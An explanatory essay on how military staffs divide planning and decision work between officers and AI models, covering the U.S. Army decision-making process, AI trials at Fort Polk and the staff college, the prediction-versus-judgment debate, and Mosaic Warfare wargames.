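# Dividing judgment between officers and AI recommendations in military command

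## Command, staff planning and where a model's recommendation enters

Armed forces have begun to use AI models in their headquarters, where officers work out what a force will do next. The models identify the tasks in a higher command's order, estimate what an enemy may do, draft plans and rank targets. Officers remain responsible for the decision, but people disagree about which parts of the thinking behind it software should do. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a headquarters reaches a decision.

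### Command, control and the staff

*Command* is the lawful authority to direct forces, and the responsibility that goes with it. *Control* is the set of procedures and systems through which a headquarters works out a commander's decisions, passes them on and adjusts them. Under the U.S. Army's manual on both, *Mission Command* (2019), command belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters, and commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility. If a colonel lets a major decide where the artillery goes, the major answers to the colonel, but the colonel is still responsible for where it goes. Software cannot be held responsible, so an officer is responsible for using whatever a model contributes.

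Commanders of any sizeable unit work through a *staff*, the officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders. In a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers divided into battalions, these officers work in sections for intelligence, operations, supply and so on. They make recommendations but do not command. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a December 2020 guide for staff officers, opens with a rueful description of them working long hours, bleary-eyed at a whiteboard, on work that the commander may then reverse on instinct.

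Plans go out of date quickly in combat, and no commander can keep up with every decision a battle calls for. The U.S. Army therefore uses *mission command*, in which the commander states the purpose and leaves subordinates to choose the means. The Army traces this approach to Prussian reformers of the nineteenth century. When their orders no longer fit the situation, subordinates follow the *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. The Army's manual gives the example of Sicily in July 1943, where high winds blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy they found and blocked roads without waiting to regroup, and German commanders took them for a much larger force.

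This only works if subordinates understand the commander's intent, so commanders check that they do. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and intent and explain how they will carry out their part.

### The seven steps

American staffs plan using the *military decision-making process*, a seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. An older U.S. Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, lists the steps as receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval and orders production. A *course of action* is one candidate plan.

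The method is slow. A headquarters customarily leaves two-thirds of the available time to its subordinate units, and staffs in a hurry skip steps. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) reports that most trainers think skipping steps often does harm. The U.S. Army's handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* (November 2023) still aimed to reverse bad planning habits seen in exercises.

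A model can save time at almost every step, and some units have tried using one. The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Three captains on its staff described the experience for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave his account in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Neither account names the models.

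At receipt of mission, the brigade gets an order from the division, the next headquarters up. The commander decides how to divide the planning time, whether to shorten the process and which reconnaissance units may move immediately. Meanwhile, a model can extract the tasks, constraints and deadlines from the order and its annexes. The 3rd Brigade issued a warning order, the early notice that lets battalions begin preparing, within an hour according to the captains and in under half an hour according to Bell.

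During mission analysis, the staff works out what the problem is. It lists the order's stated and implied tasks, separates facts from assumptions, estimates the enemy's strength and likely moves, and drafts a problem statement and a mission statement. The commander approves or rewrites these, issues the intent, and approves the criteria the staff will later use to judge plans. The wording matters a good deal because, as the U.S. Army tells its staff officers, "how the problem is formulated leads to particular solutions."

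A model can now draft most of this too. Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, an instructor and a student at the Army's Command and General Staff College, report a trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did a mission analysis by hand in about five hours. Two other students, using AI agents, took two hours, including one hour to set up the agents. An *AI agent* is software that uses a model to carry out a series of steps towards a goal without instructions for each step. The agents ran on an equivalent of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is far weaker than those of late 2026. They produced task lists, an enemy estimate, both statements and the proposed criteria for judging plans.

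Weist and Kepley thought the machine's two statements were clearer than the students' versions. They rated the whole briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The briefing lacked risk assessments because the instructions had gaps. The percentages deserve little weight because they come from a single trial and Weist and Kepley do not explain who did the scoring. The trial is firmer evidence that a model of that generation could draft a usable problem statement.

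In course of action development, the staff creates candidate plans, following the commander's guidance on what is decisive and where to take risks. The 3rd Brigade did not use the software for this step. Its plans officer developed the concepts at the map with the commander and the operations officer. Bell gave a technical reason, telling reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space." The captains objected more on principle, because this is the step where a headquarters decides where to concentrate its forces and how much risk to accept. A better model could resolve Bell's objection but would leave most of theirs in place. Others have used AI for this step anyway. Gallitelli (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that a staff usually has time to evaluate two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT, an experimental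 Army planning tool, can generate dozens.

Course of action analysis is a war game. Officers play each plan forward, move by move, against a colleague who acts for the enemy, and note where it fails. The commander decides which plans to war-game. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which the staff college tried language models at this step as well. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer, who runs the staff, used a model to generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early, and brought them to the staff's coordination meeting.

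During course of action comparison, the staff scores the remaining plans against the approved criteria, often in a weighted table. A model can fill in this table in seconds, but some entries will be much better than others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. Software can calculate how far a shell will fly much more reliably than it can predict whether an enemy colonel will lose his nerve.

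The commander sets the weights in the table because choosing them is a matter of judgment, not prediction. *Judgment* is deciding what matters, how much, and which risks are acceptable (some authors also include framing the problem). A *prediction* is an estimate of what is the case or what will follow from an action.

The commander approves the course of action and may accept the staff's plan, change it or ask for another. A model can rank the options and recommend one. The captains write that their brigade never let software determine the intent, select the decisive operation, authorize fire, accept risk or sign orders.

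Orders production turns the chosen plan into a document battalions can act on. At Fort Polk, the plans officer stood at the map and talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed what he said. Half an hour later, a model had turned the transcript into a first-draft brigade order in the correct format. The brigade produced three full orders this way, each in about 23 hours. The tools' polished prose also contained wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), control measures that did not exist, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains report that section chiefs caught these errors, but their account cannot include any that went unnoticed.

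### A river line and three plans

The later arguments use an invented case in which a brigade must hold a river line against an attack. A model generates three plans and estimates, for each, the chance of holding the line and the brigade's own casualties.

| Plan | Chance of holding | Casualties | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: defend at the river | 70% | 120 | |
| B: defend in depth | 80% | 200 | |
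| C: strike first with long-range fires | 85% | 150 | Danger to a town |

Defending in depth means placing units in successive positions behind the river, so that an enemy who crosses must fight through each in turn. Long-range fires are rockets and artillery, which would hit the enemy before the attack gets under way.

C is more likely to hold than B, with fifty fewer casualties, so the town is the only reason to consider B. A staff whose criteria left out civilians could drop B before the commander ever saw it, without making any error in arithmetic. If the commander rules out C, the choice is between A and B, and the option that is more likely to hold, by ten percentage points, also brings eighty more casualties. Calculation cannot settle whether the better chance justifies the added casualties, because that depends on what lies behind the river and on what this commander is prepared to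 accept.

The percentages are predictions about how people will behave. If the enemy attacks more boldly than the model assumes, A could be a better choice than B. The list of options may also be too short. If the division needs only two days' delay, a fighting withdrawal might achieve that with fewer losses, but defining the problem as "hold the river line" excludes this option before anyone draws up a plan.

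### Recommending, deciding, executing and the loop

Recommending plan C means putting it forward with reasons or a score. Deciding on it means committing the brigade, and executing it means firing the rockets, which involves many smaller decisions about targets and timing. A *decision-support system* is software that offers information, predictions or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. In theory, such a system only recommends. Maven, the American targeting system, is a well-known example.

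Writers on military AI usually describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop". With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene. Under plan C, an officer who approves each rocket strike is in the loop, while an officer who watches software match launchers to targets and can stop it is on the loop.

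These labels are important for weapons because they show whether a person stands between the machine and the strike. They are a poor guide to planning because they cover only its last moment. Two colonels in different brigades might each read the river plans and choose B. In one brigade, the staff wrote the problem statement, picked the criteria and drew the plans at the map, and used a model only to estimate casualties. In the other, agents like those at the staff college did all of this, and the colonel first saw the results in a briefing. Both colonels are in the loop, so the label alone does not distinguish the two brigades.

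Commanders have always chosen among options that other people framed, so having a model draft those options may change less than it seems, provided the commander still analyzes the mission independently. In the process described by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the commander carries out a mission analysis separately from the staff and can check the staff's work against it. A commander who skips this step has no independent check on the staff's work, whether people or a model produced it. But officers on a staff also argue with one another, and Weist and Kepley acknowledge the worry that a model's tidy draft may hide trade-offs that such debate would bring out. They believe careful human review solves this problem, but their trial did not test that.

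Madison and colleagues expect future systems to prepare orders and plans with little human oversight, while people keep the critical decisions. But if preparing a plan includes drawing up the options, the system will have made much of the decision before an officer sees it. Madison and colleagues also use "out-of-the-loop" to describe a state of mind in which people monitoring an AI system lose track of the situation and become unable to intervene effectively. This can happen even if the design formally keeps them in the loop and gives them the power to intervene.

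In the river decision, someone has to frame the problem and the options, predict the results of each plan, weigh soldiers' lives against the town and the river line, choose a plan, and check the work. An officer could do any of these tasks, and so, at least in form, could a machine, which raises the question of who should do each one.

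## The view that machines predict and commanders judge

One common answer is that machines should predict and commanders should judge. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former U.S. Navy intelligence officer, made a detailed case for it, first in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution, and then in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), a longer journal article. They also draw the stronger conclusion that the more an army relies on AI, the more its people matter.

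### Bread, butter and judgment

The argument starts from the observation that when bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Machine learning has likewise made prediction cheaper. Goldfarb and Lindsay use "prediction" in the statistician's broad sense of filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a drone image as well as forecasting where the tank will be tomorrow.

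Besides prediction, a decision takes data to predict from, judgment about what is worth having, and action. Goldfarb and Lindsay use the example of rain in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a summary of their article for a general audience in The National Interest. A machine can estimate the chance of rain, but somebody still has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. Good data and clear judgment complement prediction, so they become more valuable as machines make prediction easier.

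In war, judgment in this sense means setting a force's objectives and the limits on how it may pursue them. Sometimes a commander can do this in advance by stating exactly which action should follow each prediction. Software can then apply that judgment to thousands of cases, and authority tends to concentrate at the top. When the right action depends on local details, someone has to judge each case separately, and authority spreads to lower ranks. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses point straight to a treatment, while treatment for diabetes or depression depends a good deal on the patient. They think decisions in combat are usually more like the second kind.

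They sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automate (logistics, administration) | Risky to automate (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines together (intelligence, planning) | Leave to people (strategy, command) |

In war, combat reports are unreliable, and governments, allies and officers disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine in 2022, even with the best available data and assessments. If software becomes good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will pose a different one by inventing tactics that are hard to detect, feeding the software false data, or presenting targets that are morally harder to strike. So people matter more, down to the corporal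 who has to work out whether a prediction rests on sound data and whether acting on it would help the mission.

This conclusion combines two reasons for needing people. In planning, where data may be plentiful, an army needs people because no prediction can settle what matters. In command, where data are poor, prediction is still difficult, and an army needs people partly because machines predict badly. The bread-and-butter argument therefore supports only the claim about planning. The claim about command weakens as machines improve.

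### Why war is short of both

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, attributes the shortage to weak institutions. Commercial AI succeeds where there are institutions such as courts, technical standards, shared databases, and firms with fairly clear goals, while war tends to break out where institutions are weak. Lindsay checks war against eight conditions under which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell expect machine learning to work well. The conditions include well-defined inputs and outputs, large data sets, clear feedback, and a problem that does not change quickly. Only tolerance for error seems to him easier to meet in war, though a hostage rescue leaves no room for error.

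Parts of this view are out of date. One of the eight conditions is that a task should not need long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge or common sense. Models of late 2026 handle such chains well, and even the GPT-4.1 agents in the staff college trial produced a usable mission analysis. Lindsay also joked in 2023 that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran, and that AI tools helped them rank targets and assemble strike packages.

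Lindsay's point about change has held up better. When an enemy changes methods, older data becomes misleading for any model, though a stronger model may need less data to adapt. Better software also does not resolve disagreements between allies over war aims.

He also claims that automation follows routine. He expected AI to do best in supply, personnel and much intelligence work, because armies already run these through standard forms and procedures, which generate the data that software needs. By 2026 he had shifted his emphasis towards the staff. Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026) quotes him as saying that decision-support systems, including whatever goes into planning operations, are "where the real action is."

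Lindsay expects these systems to need a lot of human upkeep. He cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. Parnas observed that military software became dependable only through repairs in the field, with programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships and debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. Lindsay expects more AI to mean more of this work, and more negotiation over who may use which data. That is a reason to employ more people, but many of them would be technicians and data managers who have no say in whether a brigade accepts 200 casualties.

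### Probability times value

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the economic argument a formal shape. They start from the usual theory of choice under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff. For a plan *x* that may lead to several outcomes *o*, this is

score(*x*) = Σ P(*o* | *x*) × *u*(*o*)

where P(*o* | *x*) is the probability of the outcome if the commander adopts the plan, and *u*(*o*) is the value of that outcome. The machine supplies P and the commander supplies *u*.

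Textbooks usually assume that the decision-maker already knows *u*, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to spend time and effort working it out. They call this work judgment. When a bank suspects that a card payment is fraudulent, it needs to know the probability of fraud and also how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer or by paying a thief.

In the river-line case, suppose each casualty counts as 1, holding the line as V, losing it as zero, and harm to the town as H. Each plan's score is then its chance of holding the line multiplied by V, minus its casualties. For plan C, H is also subtracted.

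| Plan | Score if V = 1,000 | Score if V = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| A: defend at the river | 700 − 120 = 580 | 420 − 120 = 300 |
| B: defend in depth | 800 − 200 = 600 | 480 − 200 = 280 |
| C: strike first | 850 − 150 − H = 700 − H | 510 − 150 − H = 360 − H |

A commander who values the line at 1,000 should choose C if H is below 100 and B if H is above 100. A commander who values it at 600 should choose C if H is below 60 and A if H is above 60. The same predictions therefore lead to three different choices without any error by the machine.

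Plan B's better chance of holding the line is worth a tenth of V, and B brings eighty more casualties than A, so the two plans tie at V = 800. To choose between them, the colonel only has to judge whether the line is worth more or less than 800 casualties, without putting an exact value on it.

Small errors in the predictions matter too. At V = 1,000, B scores only 20 points more than A, so if B's true chance of holding is 77% rather than 80%, A is the better plan. Nobody can estimate an enemy's behaviour that precisely. H combines a prediction with a value judgment. Suppose the commander counts the death of a resident as three casualties. If the model predicts that the strikes will kill thirty residents, H is 90 and C is the best plan at V = 1,000. If it predicts forty deaths, H is 120 and B is best. A commander who chooses a figure for H directly is therefore also predicting how many residents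 will die, perhaps without noticing.

Agrawal and colleagues also work out when better prediction makes judgment more valuable. In military terms, suppose a colonel can stay put, which is safe, or counterattack, which is worthwhile only in some circumstances, and the enemy may come by the bridge or by the ford. Once the colonel knows it will be the bridge, he has only one counterattack to think through, and his thinking is more likely to be useful. Prediction and judgment then reinforce each other. But a colonel who can quickly think through both cases beforehand gains less from the prediction, and in the model the two become substitutes. If the question is so hard that thinking it through would take too long, the colonel stays put and the prediction changes nothing. Better prediction therefore makes judgment more valuable over a middle range of difficulty, and an army under time pressure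 can easily fall outside that range.

The mathematics assumes a single decision-maker, but in war the enemy also makes decisions. At the river, the enemy's plan of attack depends partly on how the brigade defends. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only people can judge, so their result is not evidence against the view that a model could supply the values as well.

People may not exercise more judgment when it becomes more valuable. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that people matter more is about the value of judgment, and a busy headquarters may still use too little of it.

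### Four steps of a choice

Three U.S. Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), turned the same idea into a working procedure in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*. They object to asking whether people or algorithms should make life-and-death choices, because a choice has several steps and each step can go to whichever does it better.

DeWees and colleagues divide a decision into four steps. First, someone lists the alternatives, which at the river are plans A, B and C. Second, someone defines the possible results of each plan: the line holds or falls, with a certain number of casualties and a certain amount of harm to the town. Third, someone estimates how likely each result is under each plan. Finally, someone values the results in a common unit, so that lives and ground can be compared. DeWees and colleagues would give the first three steps to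 algorithms, with occasional human input, and keep the fourth entirely for people.

DeWees and colleagues' case is strongest for having machines estimate probabilities. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and most cannot combine even two conditional probabilities correctly. Officers may still correct an estimate when they can see that the training data were unrepresentative, but DeWees and colleagues want those corrections to be small.

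For the fourth step, they suggest assigning points to outcomes. A commander might give 1,000 points to sinking an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss would then score 1,000, the same as sinking two carriers and losing two jets. If the commander strongly prefers one of these results, the points need changing. Software could present commanders with a series of such hypothetical choices until the points match the commanders' preferences.

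DeWees and colleagues think a record of this kind would let subordinates act for an absent commander and would convey the commander's values better than the most carefully written intent. That seems doubtful, because a battalion that knows V = 1,000 knows how much the line is worth but not why. If the division withdraws overnight and the line stops mattering, the battalion could tell from a sentence explaining the line's purpose, but not from the number, that it should stop defending the line.

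### Where the division breaks down

Somebody has to think of a plan before anyone can score it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's four components of a decision (data, prediction, judgment and action) do not obviously include this step, and DeWees and colleagues assign it to the algorithm. But the list of A, B and C omits the fighting withdrawal, and no choice of V and H can add it. In the brigade at Fort Polk, people still came up with the plans.

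DeWees and colleagues reply that software can search far more possibilities than a staff and will find some that officers would miss, while people contribute imagination and starting assumptions. This is a fair point about the number of plans, but fifty plans can all rest on the same bad assumption.

Lindsay's 2023 article suggests another defence, that programs that generate text and designs also work by statistical prediction. They do, and this saves the theory, but it also makes the theory much less useful. If drafting a plan counts as prediction, so does nearly everything a staff produces, and a headquarters can no longer use "machines predict, commanders judge" to decide who should draw up the options.

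The economists have since revised their account. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgment into two abilities. *Opportunity judgment* is spotting a chance to start or improve something, and *payoff judgment* is knowing which action to take in a given situation. A colonel who notices that the division needs only two days' delay is using opportunity judgment. In their model, better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment, but not always that of payoff judgment, the kind the original argument was about. They also write that generative AI provides aspects of both. That is a considerable concession, given that Goldfarb is a co-author. On this account, people still have an important job in framing the problem, but they share it with AI.

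Predictions depend on earlier choices. To estimate the chance of "holding the line," someone must first decide whether that means for a day or a week, and whether a line with one lost crossing still counts as held. A prediction of "200 casualties" may mean a figure close to 200 or an even chance of 50 or 350, and the difference matters to a brigade that could not fight on after losing 300 soldiers. Elise Annett and James Giordano make this point in an article for the National Defense University. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises their view as being that AI systems determine which data are "viable and valuable" and which options commanders see.

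Goldfarb and Lindsay would accept most of that. They say that people must decide which data to collect and which predictions to make, and they count these decisions as judgment. This preserves their claim that people matter, but those people may be a contractor's engineers who defined "held" a year before the battle. Goldfarb and Lindsay leave open who makes such judgments and when. The division between prediction and judgment does not answer that question, which is probably the most important one for a commander who is responsible for the result.

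Commanders often learn what they value by looking at their options. A colonel might set V at 1,000 and H at 50, see that C ranks first, and find that unacceptable. The colonel has then discovered that H is above 100. DeWees and colleagues allow for this by using hypothetical choices to draw out values that a commander could not have stated unprompted. Agrawal and colleagues also treat values as something a person has to discover.

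If so, the commander goes back and forth between options and values, so the fourth step does not simply follow the other three. The software that picks the options then has some influence over the values, even though the commander alone enters the numbers. A colonel who has seen only three plans, all of which involve fighting for the river, may come to care more about the river. The commander may also adjust the points until the favoured plan wins, and the calculation then adds only an appearance of rigour.

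DeWees and colleagues argue that commanders already put a value on lives. Anyone who chooses B over A on these estimates has in effect valued the line at 800 or more. Writing the figure down makes the commander answerable for it and keeps the trade-off from being hidden in the machine.

A critic can accept the arithmetic and still object that the commander may not have reasoned from the trade-off a choice implies, and might not accept the same trade-off at the next river. Some moral limits also rule out trade-offs altogether. A rule that forbids strikes near the town excludes C even if V is a million, whereas in the points system a high enough V always outweighs the harm to the town. DeWees and colleagues acknowledge that ethical theories differ on whether to make such trade-offs, but their procedure requires the numbers anyway.

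This problem affects Goldfarb and Lindsay's view less. A commander who looks at the three predictions, refuses to put a figure on the town, and chooses B is still exercising judgment in their sense. The four-step procedure, however, requires that figure. DeWees and colleagues write that if commanders will not bear the moral burden of stating these trade-offs, the whole scheme "will collapse."

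## The view that people command while machines control a disaggregated force

In the river decision so far, one colonel picks from a short list of plans and a brigade carries out the choice. Some American defence researchers doubt that this would be possible in a war with China or Russia, because they expect jamming and missile strikes to cut headquarters off from much of the force. They propose to fight with many small units, some crewed and some uncrewed, which software would group under whichever commanders could still reach them. They call this division of work "human command and machine control."

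### What a disaggregated decision network is

The phrase has no settled definition in military doctrine, but its parts are easier to define. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, describes a battle network as five functions: sensors collect information, communicators pass it on, processors analyse it, a decider picks a course of action, and effectors carry it out. A tank combines all five in one vehicle.

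A *decision network* consists of the people and machines that share a decision, the links between them, and their decision rights. (Statisticians use the same term for a diagram of choices, chances and payoffs.) *Decision rights* determine who or what may make each choice. A program might have the right to pick a launcher, while only a major may approve the target. The network is *disaggregated* when its functions are spread across many small parts that commanders or software can recombine, instead of being concentrated in a few large units or headquarters.

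Writers often confuse disaggregation with distribution and decentralisation. A force is *distributed* when it is spread over a wide area, and *decentralised* when junior commanders have the right to decide. Three identical rocket batteries twenty kilometres apart are distributed, and they become disaggregated if any battery's radar can guide any other's launcher. The force is still as centralised as before if the colonel approves every launch.

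A 2025 paper from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, cites the military theorist Milan Vego's view that centralised control leaves lower levels of command with less certainty, while decentralised control works only if higher headquarters is willing to accept more uncertainty.

### Who does what

The fullest account of human command and machine control is *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, originated the concept and sponsored the study, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office behind it.

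In their scheme, the commander first decides on an overall approach based on the intent of higher headquarters. The commander then enters the tasks into a computer, with their priority, timing, place and acceptable risk, and adds an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software identifies which units are in contact, and the commander decides which of those it may use.

Next, the software queries each available unit about what it could contribute, and the unit replies with its position, condition and equipment. Clark and colleagues call this reply a bid and compare the process to a ride-hailing app matching drivers to passengers. The software uses the bids to compose courses of action, each of which specifies the units for every task, their tactics and their movements. It tests candidates in a simulation and then presents one or more to the commander, who chooses one or changes the task and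 runs the program again.

At the river, the colonel might enter "hold the line for two days, accept up to 200 casualties, no strikes near the town." The limit on strikes serves the purpose that DeWees and colleagues intended for points, but the software could still offer only versions of A and B, not C, the fighting withdrawal.

The machine's share is larger than the word "control" suggests. Clark and colleagues let the commander set the level of risk, but the software works out where the forces go. The brigade at Fort Polk kept that step, composing courses of action, for its people.

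They also expect the boundary between human and machine roles to move. Commanders would scrutinise the software's proposals closely at first and accept them more readily as it built up a track record, and it might eventually issue the orders itself. In 2020 they wrote that a system that chose its own tasks, wrote its own orders and approved its own plan would be general AI, while their scheme needed only narrow programs. They could treat that as a technical limit then, but keeping it is now a matter of choice, since the agents in the staff college trial already drafted a mission statement.

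Review also takes time. While the commander reads the proposals, units may move away, lose contact or come under fire, making the proposals out of date. Clark and colleagues accept that the need to review plans limits how many tasks one commander can manage.

### Why small units multiply the choices

The brigade might have three rocket batteries at the river, each with its own radar, command post and launcher. If each battery can use only its own equipment, the brigade has three ways to find and hit a target. If any radar can feed any command post, and any command post can direct any launcher, it has 27 (3 × 3 × 3).

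Suppose the enemy destroys one battery's radar, another's command post and the third's launcher. No battery can fire in the old arrangement, because each relies on its own components. In the new one, any surviving radar, command post and launcher can work together. Two of each remain, which makes eight working combinations, and both launchers can keep firing as long as the links hold.

Planning gets harder for the same reason. A staff assigning three whole batteries to three tasks, one to each, has six possible plans to consider. If it assigns the radars, command posts and launchers separately, with one of each per task, it has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. With four batteries and four tasks, it has 24 plans for whole batteries and 13,824 for separate parts. At one minute per plan, the staff would need 24 minutes to consider the first set and more than nine days to consider the second.

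No staff works through the whole list. Experience lets officers discard most combinations at a glance. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021), Clark argued that this is the weakness, because hurried staffs fall back on doctrine or habit, which an enemy can predict. Software could search more widely and propose something the enemy does not expect.

Counting combinations slightly overstates the advantage of a disaggregated force. The twenty-seven combinations still contain only three launchers, and some will be useless because a radar is behind a hill. An enemy also doesn't need to counter each combination separately if jamming the links disables them all.

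A later report from the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, gives a further reason to want many combinations. It contrasts "forecast-centric" planning, which commits early to the plan most likely to succeed, with planning that keeps options open for as long as possible. If the brigade fires all its rockets on the first morning, for example, it has none left when the enemy turns up at another crossing. A table that scores three plans once, by their chance of holding the line, omits the value of those later choices, though a score like the one in the previous section could in principle include it.

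The Hudson report also warns that if the software learns from its own results, an enemy could stage feints that make bad plans appear to work, so that the software keeps recommending them.

### Command that follows the radio links

Clark and colleagues would let command relationships follow whatever communications links survive, whereas armies usually decide who commands whom and then try to build a network to match. Their software would divide a large force into cells, each under a commander who can reach its units. It would make every cell small enough for one person to manage and keep closely related tasks together, so that commanders who cannot reach each other do not pursue conflicting aims.

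The Hudson report suggests that command go to whichever qualified person is at the point in the network with the most links. For example, if a colonel's headquarters can reach two of eight units and a major at a forward post can reach five, the major would take command.

Armies already decide in advance who takes over when a commander is killed. This rule would decide by counting links, so the commander could change several times a day. The number of links does not show who understands the situation, so much depends on how "qualified" is defined. An enemy could also influence who commands by jamming selectively. Since the U.S. Army vests command in an individual, a colonel would presumably have to approve such a rule before the fighting began.

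McGiffin draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology. He writes about Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. He argues that commanders historically had to delegate because they were too far from the fighting to see it and respond in time. If sensors and AI remove that delay, commanders have less need to delegate, and mission command may have to change.

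Both arguments can be right under different conditions. McGiffin assumes the military succeeds in connecting its forces, while Clark and colleagues assume a capable enemy will often break the connections. In *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, a later paper by Hudson and an industry association, Seraphin argues that the Pentagon's programme confuses fighting together with exchanging data, and recommends delegating key decisions to the field.

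### The wargames behind Mosaic Warfare

CSBA tested the concept in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, an American force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. In the second, the force confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbours. In the third and hardest, it faced a network of missiles, radars and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya.

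Each game compared two American teams with forces of roughly equal total capability. The traditional team had the ships, aircraft and troops that the Pentagon already planned to buy, and made its plans by hand. The Mosaic team had many smaller units, a command cell, and three planning cells that used a simple stand-in for the control software. The stand-in predates today's language models and worked like an auction. Each turn, it gave each cell three courses of action, each with a single score.

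Players quickly accepted most of its proposals, including some unusual ones. They planned faster than the traditional team and with less variation, partly because they saw the proposals as "85 percent solutions" that needed only adjustment. They also ran more operations at once. In the third game, the Mosaic team reached its objectives in two of the three phases, and the traditional team never reached them. The Mosaic team lost more units, but these were mostly small or unmanned, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

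The researchers measured each force's complexity by counting the possible combinations of sensors, command posts and weapons and taking the natural logarithm. The three batteries at the river score about 1.1 when self-contained and 3.3 when disaggregated. In the third game, even the lower quartile of the Mosaic scores was above the upper quartile of the traditional ones. But splitting units into parts raises this score almost by definition. Higher complexity matters only if it confuses the enemy, and the games could not test that because the enemy followed a script, which the organisers could adjust.

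The speed result is also hard to interpret. The Mosaic team had more people in total than the traditional team, as well as different forces and a different planning method, so nobody can tell which difference made it faster. Clark and colleagues concede that a simulation tool might have helped the traditional team too.

The third game suggests that delegation, like software, can save time. Returning players on the traditional team assumed that subordinate units would use mission command, stopped planning every tactic for them, and narrowed the gap in the number of simultaneous operations. But as losses mounted, tactics mattered more, and the team took so long to plan the fifth turn that it had no time left for the sixth.

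The finding on trust is the weakest, because players can accept a plan without having good reason to trust it. Players tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics without much questioning, and they relied on the figure of merit even though it was not a true measure of a force's capability. The program could not explain how a proposed force would fight when players wanted to know. A commander who rejected all three options could not write a different plan and could only change the task and run the program again. The organisers wanted this rule to stop players from slipping back into familiar tactics, but it also made acceptance the easiest choice.

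The games' main assumption was that the control software would exist and work. They made similar assumptions about supply, autonomous vehicles, and compatible radios. Planning models have improved greatly since 2020, and experiments with newer ones have begun to test the assumption about software. But better models do not get fuel to a small drone boat or make one service's radios work with another's. The models may also lack data. Clark and colleagues point out that little training data would exist for jamming enemy radars, and some of it would come from simulated radars.

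*Mosaic Warfare* (Jensen and Paschkewitz, 2019) describes two other sets of games from the same programme. Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA, so the paper is not an independent check on that study. It also reports that human experts with planning aids stood in for the control software in the CSBA games.

In twelve games at Marine Corps University, an American force outnumbered five to one had to delay an enemy brigade. Live players commanded the enemy, and different people played each time. In six games the defenders had a conventional battalion, and in the other six they had a comparably powerful force with half its systems unmanned. The mixed force used drones and loitering munitions to pick off key enemy equipment, and each time it broke the enemy into smaller groups. Jensen and Paschkewitz do not report how long either force delayed the enemy.

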